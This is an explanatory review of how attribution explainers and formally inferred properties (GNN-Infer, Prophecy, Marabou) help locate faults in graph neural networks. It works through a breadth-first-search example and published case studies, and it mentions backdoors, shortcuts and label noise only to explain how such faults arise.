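# Evaluating explanations of graph neural networks as debugging aids

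## Graph neural networks, their faults and two kinds of explanation

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them, and predicts something about a node, a link or the whole graph. Social networks, molecules and computer programs can all be represented as graphs. Engineers use GNNs to detect fake accounts, recommend products, find faults in software and search for drugs. For example, *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* presents GEMS, a GNN that outputs a number for how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. The nodes of its input graph are the molecule's atoms and the protein's amino acids, and a link joins an atom to an amino acid when they lie within 5 ångströms of each other.

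Graph neural networks (GNNs) make mistakes, and the people who build or use them want to know why. Two kinds of explanation may help. An attribution scores or selects the nodes, links and features of one input by their influence on one prediction. A checkable property is a statement of the form "if the input meets this condition, the model gives this output", which people can test on data or sometimes prove. Comparing the two requires knowing how a GNN computes its output and what can go wrong in that computation.

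### Message passing

A GNN works in layers. In each layer every node receives a message along each of its incoming links, combines the messages, and updates the numbers that describe it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Properties of Graph Neural Network*, write the update of node *i* as

$$x_i' = f_{upd}\big(x_i,\ f_{agg}(\{f_{msg}(x_j, x_i, e_{ji}) : (j,i)\in E\})\big)$$

Here $x_i$ holds the features of node *i* (a list of numbers), $e_{ji}$ holds the features of the link from *j* to *i*, and $E$ is the set of all links. The function $f_{msg}$ computes one message per incoming link, $f_{agg}$ combines any number of messages into one, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and $f_{upd}$ merges the result with the node's existing features. Training sets the weights inside $f_{msg}$ and $f_{upd}$. Every node uses the same functions, so one GNN can process graphs of any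 size and shape. After one layer, a node's features depend on its direct neighbours, after two layers on its neighbours' neighbours, and so on.

A small model makes this concrete. Breadth-first search is a textbook procedure for finding every node that one can reach from a starting node: mark the start as visited, then at each step mark every node that has a link from a visited one. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, trained GNNs to imitate the single steps of this and other algorithms, and Nguyen and colleagues built on that work to get models whose correct behaviour they knew in advance. Each node carries one feature, $s_i$, equal to 1 if the node is visited and 0 if it is not. The message is the sender's value, the aggregation is the maximum, and the update passes the result on unchanged:

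$$s_i' = \max_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\cup\{i\}} s_j$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of nodes with a link into *i*. The node's own value counts too, because the builders give every node a link to itself.

For example, an unvisited node 0 has incoming links from node 1, which is visited, and nodes 2 and 4, which are not. Their messages are 1, 0 and 0, node 0's own value is 0, and the maximum of the four is 1. The GNN therefore outputs "visited" for node 0, as breadth-first search requires.

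Nguyen and colleagues set up this reference model by hand, so anyone can see which rule it follows. They also trained 17 GNNs on the same task, of which 13 reached full accuracy and the worst reached 0.63. Readers cannot tell which rule a trained network follows by looking at its learned weights.

### What goes wrong

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define a bug as contamination in learning or prediction that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. They worked with image classifiers and sorted bugs by whether the contamination was in the training data, the model, or the input at prediction time. A slightly finer sorting is useful for GNNs because different faults need different repairs.

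The data may contain mislabelled nodes, or links that are fake or missing, as *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (2024) describes. Suppose the example graph was recorded without its link from node 1 to node 0. The GNN then takes the maximum over zeros only and outputs "unvisited", even though it applied the correct rule. Wrong labels do harm during training, and *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) points out that message passing can spread their effect to other nodes. Mislabelling that follows a pattern is especially troublesome. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) introduces a benchmark for such errors and singles out the labels that language models get wrong.

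Some data faults make a model look better than it is. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov et al., 2023) found many duplicate nodes in squirrel and chameleon, two popular datasets built from networks of Wikipedia pages. Copies of one node can appear in both the training and test data, so a GNN can score well by memorising. Removing the duplicates drastically changed the models' relative performance. The uncleaned versions are still in standard use. For example, *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) reports its main results on them and gives results on the cleaned versions separately.

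A second fault is a misleading pattern, where the data are accurate but contain a shortcut. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) gives the example of handwritten digits turned into graphs, in which each node is a patch of the image and its feature is the patch's average colour. If colour correlates with the digit in the training set, a GNN tends to use the colour. It then does excellently on similar data but little better than chance once the colour is gone. The paper calls the part of the graph that determines the label "causal" and the part that merely correlates with it "spurious". Something similar could happen in breadth-first search. If the nodes with three or more incoming links were exactly those about to become visited in every training graph, a GNN that sums its messages could learn to count links and ignore which nodes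 are visited, and it would still get node 0 right.

A backdoor is a pattern of this sort that an attacker plants so that a small trigger in the input forces a chosen output. Nguyen and colleagues describe how one might work against a GNN that detects fake accounts. The attacker gets a few real users to like a particular page. A GNN trained on data that includes these users learns to associate the page with real people, and may then classify fake accounts that like the page as real. A well-made backdoor needs only a few poisoned samples and does not change accuracy on clean test data, so ordinary testing does not reveal it.

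Some GNN designs cannot represent the task. A one-layer GNN cannot predict the outcome of two steps of breadth-first search, because a node whose only visited neighbour is two links away receives no message from it, whatever the weights. Real cases are often less clear-cut. Veličković and colleagues trained GNNs on graphs of 20 nodes and tested them on larger ones. With the mean as the aggregation, average accuracy per step on reachability fell from 100% at 20 nodes to 27% at 100 nodes, while with the maximum it stayed above 99.9%. A footnote in the paper explains that each of the designs can learn the search rule on its own, but here the GNNs had to learn shortest paths at the same time, and the mean-based one used most of its capacity on those. The mean-based design therefore suited the combined task badly, but its low score does not show that it is incapable of breadth-first search.

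The last kind of fault is a coding error. Adebayo and colleagues mention code that accidentally resets a model's weights. For the example model, the obvious one is a forgotten self-link. Veličković and colleagues add a self-link to every node so that nodes can more easily retain their own state. Without it, the starting node would go back to "unvisited" at the first step, because all its neighbours are unvisited. Node 0 would again come out right, since node 1's message still reaches it, so a practitioner who looked only at node 0 would miss the error.

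### Noticing, locating, repairing

Adebayo and colleagues use "model debugging" to mean diagnosing and fixing model errors. Diagnosis has two separate steps, noticing that the model errs and then locating the cause. Both must happen before anyone can change the model or the data to stop the error.

Test accuracy is often enough to show that a GNN has a fault, as when it scores 0.63 on breadth-first search. But it doesn't reveal backdoors, shortcuts that also work on the test set, or leaked duplicates, and it is doubtful whether explanations can reveal them either. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that explanations have often confirmed a spurious signal that somebody already suspected, but seem to struggle when the signal is unexpected. Explanations may therefore be good for locating the cause of a fault but bad for noticing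 that the fault exists, and an experiment that tells participants what to look for measures only how well they help locate the cause.

Locating a fault is hard because different faults can produce the same symptom. If the GNN wrongly outputs "unvisited" for node 0, the link from node 1 may be missing from the data, training may have produced bad weights, or the code may drop messages. The repair would be to restore the link, retrain the GNN, or correct the code, respectively.

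Repairs can have side effects. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* notes that deleting a suspect node from a graph also deletes its links, which changes what its neighbours compute. For code repairs, *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024) cites earlier work on deep-learning programs in general, which found that fixing one bug may introduce others.

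Different people may also carry out the stages. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2024) describes two primary groups of users: AI experts, who can change the model, and domain experts, who know the subject. In its example, a medical expert sees an absurd chemical bond in the explanation of a drug prediction and reports it to an AI expert, who then changes the GNN. "Expert" can mean either, and an explanation that suits one may be of little use to the other.

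### One prediction, explained twice

For node 0, an attribution marks node 1 and the link from node 1 to node 0. Algorithms that produce attributions for a trained GNN, such as GNNExplainer, are called explainers. This attribution can be checked by hand, since removing the marked link flips the output to "unvisited" and removing the links from nodes 2 and 4 leaves it unchanged. The result applies only to this node in this graph, so the explainer must be run again for another node, and readers have to work out for themselves what the attributions have in common.

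A checkable property for the same model is: if a node has a visited incoming neighbour, the GNN outputs "visited" for that node. In symbols,

$$\exists j:\ (j,i)\in E \ \wedge\ s_j = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ s_i' = 1$$

The statement applies to every node of every graph, not only to node 0 and its neighbours. It holds because every value is 0 or 1, so the maximum of any set containing a 1 is 1.

Such proofs are not always available, and a plausible property may be false. One example is the statement that if a node and one of its incoming neighbours are both unvisited, the node stays unvisited. This is true of any graph that consists of just two nodes and the link between them (besides the self-links), but it can fail in larger graphs that contain such a pair. In a counterexample from Nguyen and colleagues, nodes 0 and 2 meet the condition, yet node 0 becomes visited because of node 1. A *likely property*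 is a statement that holds on most or all of the sampled inputs but has not been proved. GNN-Infer, Nguyen and colleagues' tool, produces many of these.

Logicians have two words for how well a set of rules matches a model. A rule is *sound* if the model also predicts every conclusion that the rule yields, on any input. A set of rules is *complete* if it yields every prediction that the model makes. The rule about visited neighbours is sound. On its own it is incomplete, because it misses a visited node whose neighbours are all unvisited. Add the rule "a visited node stays visited", and the pair accounts for every "visited" output of the example model. (Nguyen and colleagues also use both words for something else, a procedure that turns a GNN with a fixed graph structure into an ordinary neural network. There "sound" means that the two compute the same thing, and "complete" that the conversion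 always succeeds.)

Soundness ties a rule to the model, and the model may be wrong. To find a fault one also needs a *specification*, a statement of how the model ought to behave. For one step of breadth-first search Nguyen and colleagues give three requirements:

- a visited node stays visited;
- a node with a visited incoming neighbour becomes visited;
- an unvisited node whose incoming neighbours are all unvisited stays unvisited.

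For the faulty GNN with the forgotten self-link, one sound rule is that a visited node with only unvisited neighbours becomes unvisited. This rule describes the model accurately but contradicts the first requirement, so it shows both the fault and the class of inputs on which it occurs.

Breadth-first search is a favourable case because any textbook specifies what it should do. Nobody can write down in full how a fake account looks or what makes a molecule a good drug, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that most machine-learning problems come without expected properties. An expert then has to read each property and judge whether it makes sense. With attributions, the expert must also judge whether the marked part *should* have mattered. For some faults, neither properties nor attributions help much. If the link from node 1 is missing from the data, an attribution that scores only the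 links in the input cannot mark it, and every true property of the GNN will look fine because the fault is in the data.

Whether attributions or properties serve an expert better is in dispute. Nguyen and colleagues grant that attributions help experts gain an intuition for debugging, but they argue for properties because a property can describe a whole class of correct or faulty inputs. However, an attribution deals with a case the expert can inspect, while a property may be a long logical condition that the expert must first decode. Attributions can also take effort to read. Habibi and colleagues observe that the same subgraph can look quite different in two drawings, and that rules about graphs usually come with subgraphs of their own. They also note that researchers judge GNN explanations by computed scores and leave out the intended users. This leaves open whether attributions or properties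 help an expert find a fault sooner, and whether either helps more than looking at the model's predictions.

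## The case for attribution

When a GNN gives a wrong answer, a practitioner typically has little more than the trained model and the input, which are enough to run an explainer. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced an explainer for any GNN that computes with messages, aggregation and updates. The explainer can explain predictions about nodes, links and whole graphs without changing or retraining the GNN. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning*, it also works on GNNs that merge groups of atoms into larger units as they compute. Some other attribution methods do not work on these GNNs because they need each part of the output to correspond to a part of the input.

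Users also do not need a specification. In an example from Sun, Li and Dong's *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2025), an investigator who could never fully define money laundering may still recognise a suspicious loop of payments when an explainer marks one. The marked part is also small enough for an expert to judge whether its ten or so atoms or accounts make sense. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, GNNExplainer worked on the fewer than 100 nodes around a given node, and for real data they set it to return about ten nodes or links (the paper describes the limit both ways).

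Some supporters go further. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* discusses models that predict whether a drug binds to a protein, many of which turn out to use only the drug molecule. It argues that the only way to prove a model has learned the physics of binding is to observe which parts of the input it uses. "Prove" is too strong, because a model may use the right atoms and still combine them wrongly. But high test accuracy does not even establish that the model uses the right atoms.

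### How GNNExplainer works

GNNExplainer starts from the node whose prediction needs explaining and collects every node and link that can influence it. Ying and colleagues call this the computation graph, $G_c$. The explainer then looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ of it, with node features $X_S$, that is as informative as possible about the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S)$$

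$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $MI$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the prediction. The GNN is already trained, so $H(Y)$ is fixed, and maximising the mutual information means finding the subgraph on which the GNN's prediction is least uncertain.

Trying every subgraph is hopeless, as 30 links already have over a billion subsets. GNNExplainer instead gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, and a link with weight 0.5 passes on half its message. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent, the same method that trains neural networks. Since users usually want to know why the GNN chose a particular class $\hat y$, the version that Ying and colleagues run maximises the probability of that class. With the size penalty added, it minimises

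$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\ X=X_c\big) + 0.005 \sum_{j,k} \sigma(M_{jk})$$

where $\Phi$ is the GNN, $A_c$ lists the links of the computation graph, $X_c$ holds its node features, $\sigma(M)$ holds the mask weights, and $\odot$ multiplies each link by its weight. A further term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. For debugging, it is useful that $\hat y$ can also be the true label of a misclassified node. The mask then keeps the links that would lead the GNN to the correct answer.

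For the breadth-first search model, treat the output for node 0 as the probability of "visited", and let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_4$ be the weights on the links from nodes 1, 2 and 4. Only node 1 is visited, so the masked output is $m_1$ and the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log m_1 + 0.005\,(m_1+m_2+m_4)$$

If all three weights start at 0.5, this comes to about 0.70. The first term pushes $m_1$ up to 1. The other two weights, $m_2$ and $m_4$, appear only in the penalty, which pushes them down to 0, and the total falls to 0.005. Without the penalty, $m_2$ and $m_4$ would stay at 0.5.

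The last step turns weights into a subgraph. GNNExplainer searches for the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least the requested size, drops the links below it, and keeps the connected piece that contains the explained node. The requested size matters a lot because if a user asks for three links into node 0, for example, the threshold has to drop until it includes the irrelevant links from nodes 2 and 4.

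A second mask selects features. GNNExplainer replaces hidden features with values sampled from the data instead of setting them to zero, because zero can itself be informative, as it is for "unvisited".

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on graphs with planted patterns, such as 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, where the GNN had to predict each node's position in a house. GNNExplainer recovered the planted links 17.1% more accurately on average than alternatives based on gradients or attention weights. However, they set the explanation's size to the true size of the pattern, which nobody knows when debugging. They present GNNExplainer as a debugging tool, but the GNNs in these experiments were at least 95% accurate. The results therefore show that GNNExplainer can find the links a working model relies on, which is easier to verify than whether it can find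 the cause of a failure.

### Trained explainers and subgraph search

GNNExplainer has to repeat its optimisation for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trained a second neural network to predict the masks instead. For each link, their explainer, PGExplainer, takes the GNN's internal representations of the two linked nodes and the node being explained, and outputs the probability that the link belongs in the explanation. During training it samples subgraphs from these probabilities, runs the GNN on them, and adjusts its weights so that the GNN repeats its original predictions. All links and training examples share these weights, so PGExplainer can then explain new nodes without further optimisation. It scores only links, not features.

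Luo and colleagues measured performance by AUC, a score for how well a ranking separates the links that belong in the explanation from those that do not. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For predictions about whole graphs, PGExplainer improved on the best earlier method by up to 24.7%.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, object that both of these explainers score links separately, and that important links need not form a connected whole. Their explainer, SubgraphX, searches through connected subgraphs directly. It starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time until few enough remain, then repeats this many times, favouring removals that led to high scores before while still trying some that it has rarely used. The score of a subgraph $G_i$ is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing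 a joint gain among players:

$$\phi(G_i)=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{G_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{G_i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The players $P$ are the subgraph $G_i$, which counts as one player, and each node outside it. If the players join in a random order, the Shapley value of $G_i$ is the average change in the GNN's output $f$ when $G_i$ joins. Computing it exactly takes too long on a large graph, so SubgraphX includes only nodes close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph and samples some of the possible groups $S$ of players.

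Other explainers also use small subgraphs but give finer-grained explanations. *SliceGX* (2025), for example, produces a separate explanation for each chosen layer of the GNN.

### Removing links one at a time

The simplest attribution method needs no optimisation. It removes the links into node 0 one at a time, reruns the GNN after each removal, and records whether the output flips. The table shows the results for the reference model, for a model with the link-counting shortcut, and for the reference model on a changed graph where node 2 is also visited. The shortcut model outputs "visited" when a node has three or more incoming links, not counting its self-link.

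| Link removed | Reference model | Link-counting model | Reference model, node 2 also visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | visited | visited | visited |
| From node 1 | unvisited (flips) | unvisited (flips) | visited |
| From node 2 | visited | unvisited (flips) | visited |
| From node 4 | visited | unvisited (flips) | visited |
| Self-link | visited | visited | visited |

The first two models both get node 0 right, but the removals reveal a difference. The link-counting model's output depends on the link from node 2, which is unvisited, and anyone who knows breadth-first search can see that this link should not matter. Attribution is at its best in cases like this, where it exposes a shortcut from a single correct prediction and the expert needs only a sense of what is relevant. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* relies on the same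 contrast when it calls for GNNs to predict "for the 'right reason'".

The removal test does worse in the last column, where node 0 has two visited neighbours and either one suffices to make it visited. Removing a single link doesn't change the output, so the test makes it look as if no link matters. Removal tests whether a link is necessary. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that GNNExplainer's objective captures whether a subgraph is sufficient. GNNExplainer would therefore mark a link here, but probably only one of the two, because keeping both increases the size penalty. Which one it keeps depends on the starting weights. Shapley values handle this case better. The link from node 1 changes the output only if it is added before the link from node 2, which happens in half of all orders, so each link gets a score of one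 half.

The opposite problem occurs when links matter only in combination. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms), whose effect on a prediction can far exceed the sum of its bonds' individual effects. Their explainer divides the graph into clusters, then removes each cluster as a whole. They list SubgraphX among the methods that neglect such joint effects, which is hard to reconcile with its scoring of whole subgraphs.

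### Faults that attributions exposed

The most thorough demonstration on real molecules predates all of these explainers. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) asked whether models that predict binding learn the right chemistry. They invented 16 binding rules, each combining up to four common groups of atoms, such as "contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl". They labelled real molecules according to each rule and trained two kinds of GNN on the labels. To balance the data, they included 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent groups. On held-out molecules the GNNs were nearly perfect, with an AUC of at least 0.99 in all but two cases.

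To see what the GNNs had learned, McCloskey and colleagues used Integrated Gradients. This method starts from a blank molecule, whose features are all zero, and moves in small steps to the real one. At each step it records how strongly the output responds to each feature, and adds up these responses to give every atom a score. The researchers then computed a second AUC, the attribution AUC, which measures how well the scores separate the atoms named in the rule from the rest. The attribution AUC for the rule about the amine, ether and phenyl was only 0.7 for one kind of GNN and 0.6 for the other.

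A low attribution AUC might mean that the GNN has learned the wrong rule or that the attribution is wrong. McCloskey and colleagues distinguished the two by editing molecules at the atoms with unexpectedly high scores. One molecule satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule, and the GNN gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. After a small edit, it still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell to 0.20. They found at least one such counterexample for every rule without a high attribution AUC. Each counterexample demonstrates an error by the GNN, whether or not one trusts the attribution that suggested it.

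They also used a plausible hypothesis about a real protein, ADRB2, that a molecule needs a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to a charged amine in order to bind. They labelled molecules from a standard dataset by this rule, and a GNN reached an AUC of 1.0 on the held-out ones. The attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than chance, and only the charged amine consistently stood out. This helped the researchers find a molecule that violates the rule but that the GNN classified as binding with probability 0.995. The fault came from the data, in which the amine alone was enough to separate binding from non-binding molecules.

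So attributions can help people notice a fault as well as locate it, even when test accuracy is perfect. But the diagnosis depended on rules the researchers wrote themselves. Although Integrated Gradients needs no such rule, the attribution AUC cannot be computed without one. McCloskey and colleagues acknowledge that for real binding data people know neither the model's rule nor the true one, so they propose the method for testing a given hypothesis. They also did not compare their edits with edits chosen without attributions, so it is unclear how much the attributions sped up the search.

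Expert judgement can partly replace a written rule. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) compared the attributions of binding models with many annotations that experts had made before the modelling began, and found that the models identified the regions that drive binding for a wide range of proteins. More recently, *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* applied four attribution methods to GNNs and found that they often picked overlapping sets of atoms, which tended to touch the protein. All four methods rely on gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both studies suggest that chemists can make sense of attributions, but neither result is an example of finding a fault in a model.

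Singh and Mukherjea (2025), in *InteractiveGNNExplainer*, report a case closer to everyday debugging. Like GNNLens, an earlier visual tool for diagnosing GNN errors, their system displays a GNN's predictions in several linked views. It also shows the output of GNNExplainer and lets users edit the graph and immediately rerun the GNN. They tested it on Cora, a dataset of research papers linked by citations. A two-layer GNN had classified paper 1536 as "Neural Networks" when its true label was "Theory", and had made the same mistake on three of the paper's four neighbours. GNNExplainer gave all four links nearly equal scores, between 0.73 and 0.74. Singh and Mukherjea suspected the misclassified neighbours were responsible. When they removed the link to one of them, paper 2580, the prediction changed to "Theory".

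They take this as evidence that errors spread between neighbours, but they do not report removing any other link as a control. Removing the link to the correctly classified neighbour might have worked just as well. In this type of GNN, the weight of each message depends on how many links the nodes have, so deleting any link also changes the influence of the remaining ones. Paper 1536 also receives its neighbours' features, not their predicted labels. Those features may have misled the GNN about the whole group without any error spreading from one paper to another.

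The attribution may also have contributed little. Its scores were almost the same for all four links, and the idea that paper 2580 was responsible came from a separate list of the neighbours' predictions. Deleting a genuine citation changes one output but not the GNN itself, so this was at most a diagnosis. Singh and Mukherjea describe their evaluation as qualitative and call for studies with practitioners.

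Faults in how engineers prepared the graph can also make an attribution less accurate. Many GNN pipelines turn one-way links into two-way links. In breadth-first search, that would let node 0 become visited because of a node it only points to. On one synthetic dataset where direction matters, Sun and colleagues found that keeping the direction raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.793 to 0.914. They changed the graph for both the GNN and the explainer, so part of the gain may come from the GNN learning the task better.

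### From single cases to patterns

The main objection to attribution is that it explains one prediction at a time, while a fault usually affects many. Luo and colleagues make this criticism of GNNExplainer, and *Graph Data Management and Graph Machine Learning* (2025) criticizes existing explainers more generally for covering only individual inputs or specific classes.

The link-counting model shows why generalising is hard. Removing any of node 0's three incoming links flips the output, but if a node has five incoming links, removing one leaves four and the output stays the same. The same rule therefore produces an attribution that marks every link in the first case and none in the second. An expert who sees both has to work out that the model is counting links. With a fake-account detector, the expert would have to work out the rule without knowing what kind of rule to look for.

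PGExplainer only partly answers the objection. It learns from many predictions together, but users still get a separate subgraph for each. Ying and colleagues proposed combining the subgraphs into a prototype. They pick a reference node typical of a class, match the nodes in other explanations to those in its explanation, and take the median for each link. For molecules that cause mutations, the prototype contained the nitro group, which chemists know to be mutagenic. The procedure combined just ten explanations, and Ying and colleagues warn that matching becomes difficult when nodes of the same class have very different surroundings.

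Taking the median removes from the prototype any link that appears in fewer than half of the explanations, which hides any fault that affects only a minority of the class. Even without faults, a class may have no single pattern. *GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that some mutagenic molecules contain fused carbon rings and others a nitro group attached to a ring. An expert could build a prototype from misclassified cases only, since the method accepts any set of predictions, but somebody must already have noticed the errors, which is unlikely for a backdoor.

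Chemists have an easier time than fraud investigators, who have no comparable list of standard parts. Chemistry already has names for recurring groups of atoms, and chemists can count these without matching whole graphs. *CMMS-GCL* presents a model of metabolic stability, meaning how well a drug resists breakdown in the body. The researchers computed Shapley values for the bonds in 585 test molecules, selected the important bonds that occurred most often, and identified ten groups that influence stability, such as phenyl rings and ethers. *Cross-Species Multitask Learning with Molecular and ADME Descriptors* averages the scores of bonds within each molecular fragment and checks whether a fragment has the same effect in different species.

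Lu and colleagues offer a substitute that works in any field. They describe each graph by the frequencies of all 29 connected shapes of three to five nodes. Users select a group of graphs, and their tool ranks the shapes by how closely their frequency tracks the GNN's predictions within that group. It then removes a shape from the graphs and measures how much the GNN's confidence changes. The user gets a pattern for the whole group and a test of it, but has to choose a group in which the pattern is visible.

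A recurring pattern still has to be turned into a property that someone can check. Even if most explanations of molecules that a GNN calls mutagenic contain a nitro group, the GNN may still classify most molecules with a nitro group as harmless. To find out, someone has to state the condition and run the GNN on molecules that meet it, including those it classifies as harmless.

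## The case for properties inferred from a trained model

Nguyen and colleagues built GNN-Infer to automatically produce conditions that people would otherwise have to think of before testing them. It takes a trained GNN and a dataset of graphs and returns a list of properties. Each property gives a small structure that the graph must contain, a condition on the features of its nodes, and the output that follows.

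Nguyen and colleagues object that explainers leave the debugging to the expert, whereas a computer can do much of the checking of a property. It can count how often the property holds on a dataset and sometimes prove that it always holds.

The link-counting model illustrates the benefit of inferring properties. Its attributions differ completely between a node with three incoming links and a node with five, but the property "a node with three incoming links becomes visited, whatever state its neighbours are in" covers both. This property also plainly contradicts the requirement that an unvisited node with only unvisited neighbours stay unvisited.

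Computer scientists already had tools for finding and proving properties of feed-forward networks, which pass a fixed-length list of numbers through a fixed series of layers. These tools do not work directly on GNNs, because graphs vary in size and shape. *Toward the Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2022) proposed converting the GNN into a feed-forward network for one small structure at a time, so that the tools could be reused. The paper worked through the idea by hand, on small examples only, and warned that it might not scale or might become too inaccurate. Largely the same group then developed the idea into a working tool, GNN-Infer.

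### Fixing the structure

GNN-Infer first chooses which structures to analyse. It runs GNNExplainer on the prediction for every node and keeps the nodes and links with an importance score above 0.8. For node 0 of the example graph, nodes 0 and 1 and the link from 1 to 0 remain. For node 1, which is already visited and stays visited, only node 1 remains. The program gSpan then searches these subgraphs for the shapes that recur most often, ignoring node features. In the example, these shapes are a single node and a pair of linked nodes.

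With the structure fixed, converting the GNN into a feed-forward network is straightforward. Each node has a known number of incoming messages, $n$. Taking their mean multiplies each message by $1/n$ and adds the results, taking their sum does the same with a factor of 1, and taking their maximum picks the largest of $n$ numbers. A feed-forward network can do all three. The functions that compute messages and updates are already feed-forward networks, and a chain of feed-forward networks is itself one. Nguyen and colleagues prove the general result by induction. If the first $k$ layers of the GNN convert, layer $k+1$ takes their output as input and converts in the same way.

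For the two-node structure, the breadth-first search model becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} s_0' \\ s_1' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \max(s_0, s_1) \\ s_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is an ordinary function of two numbers. The converted network contains a copy of the GNN's functions for every node in the structure, so it grows with the structure. GNN-Infer therefore works with small structures.

The theorem applies to GNNs whose functions consist of linear steps, maxima and ReLUs (a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). Nguyen and colleagues left out graph attention networks, a popular design that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. These networks multiply computed quantities by each other, which the verifier GNN-Infer uses does not support.

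### Finding conditions with Prophecy

GNN-Infer next collects the places where the structure occurs in the dataset, runs the converted network on them, and passes the results to Prophecy. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced this tool, based on the observation that much of a network's logic lies in which neurons are on (output above zero) and which are off. The paper compares a pattern of on and off neurons to a path through a program, because inputs with the same pattern go through the same calculation, like runs that take the same branches.

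Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden layers:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$k_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h_1 - 0.2h_2), \qquad k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5h_1 + 0.1h_2)$$

The outputs are $y_1 = k_1 - k_2$ and $y_2 = k_2 - k_1$, and the network predicts class 1 if $y_1$ is larger. For the input $(1, -1)$, the first layer gives $(2, 0)$, the second gives $(1, 0)$, and the output is $(1, -1)$, so the network predicts class 1. Neuron $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off.

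Now take any input with the same pattern in the first layer. Since $h_1$ is on, $x_1 - x_2 > 0$, and since $h_2$ is off, $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. It follows that $k_1 = 0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, which is positive, while the sum inside $k_2$ is negative, so $k_2$ is off and $y_1 > y_2$. The result is a property that covers a whole region of inputs:

$$x_1 - x_2 > 0 \ \wedge\ x_1 + x_2 \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{class 1}$$

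To find such patterns in a large network, Prophecy records the on/off pattern for many inputs and trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the network's output from the pattern. In the example, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(4,3)$ both turn on $h_1$ and $h_2$, but only $(1,0)$ gets class 1, so Prophecy discards that pattern. Every sampled input with $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off gets class 1, so Prophecy keeps that pattern, though at this stage only as a likely property.

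In the two-node breadth-first search network, the only branch depends on whether $s_0$ or $s_1$ is larger. Prophecy infers three properties from this network: if $s_0 = 1$ then $s_0' = 1$; if $s_1 = 1$ then $s_0' = 1$; and if both are 0 then $s_0' = 0$.

Properties of larger networks are seldom as short, and those that cover more inputs tend to be harder to read. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues applied Prophecy to a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision. One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of 384,221 sample inputs, but it was a condition on neurons, which a pilot could not interpret. When the researchers translated part of it into conditions on the inputs, they got 3,600 properties from 5,532 sample inputs, or about one for every 1.5 inputs.

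### Proving them with Marabou

GNN-Infer uses the verifier Marabou to prove the properties of the converted network. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), Marabou writes the network and the property's condition as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the negation of the property's conclusion, and searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample. If Marabou proves that no solution exists, the property holds for every input that meets the condition.

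For the third property above, it would look for values with $s_0 = 0$, $s_1 = 0$, $s_0' = \max(s_0, s_1)$ and $s_0' > 0$. The maximum equals one of its two arguments, so there are two cases. If $s_0' = s_0$, then $s_0'$ is 0, which contradicts the last condition. The same happens if $s_0' = s_1$. Neither case has a solution, so the property is true.

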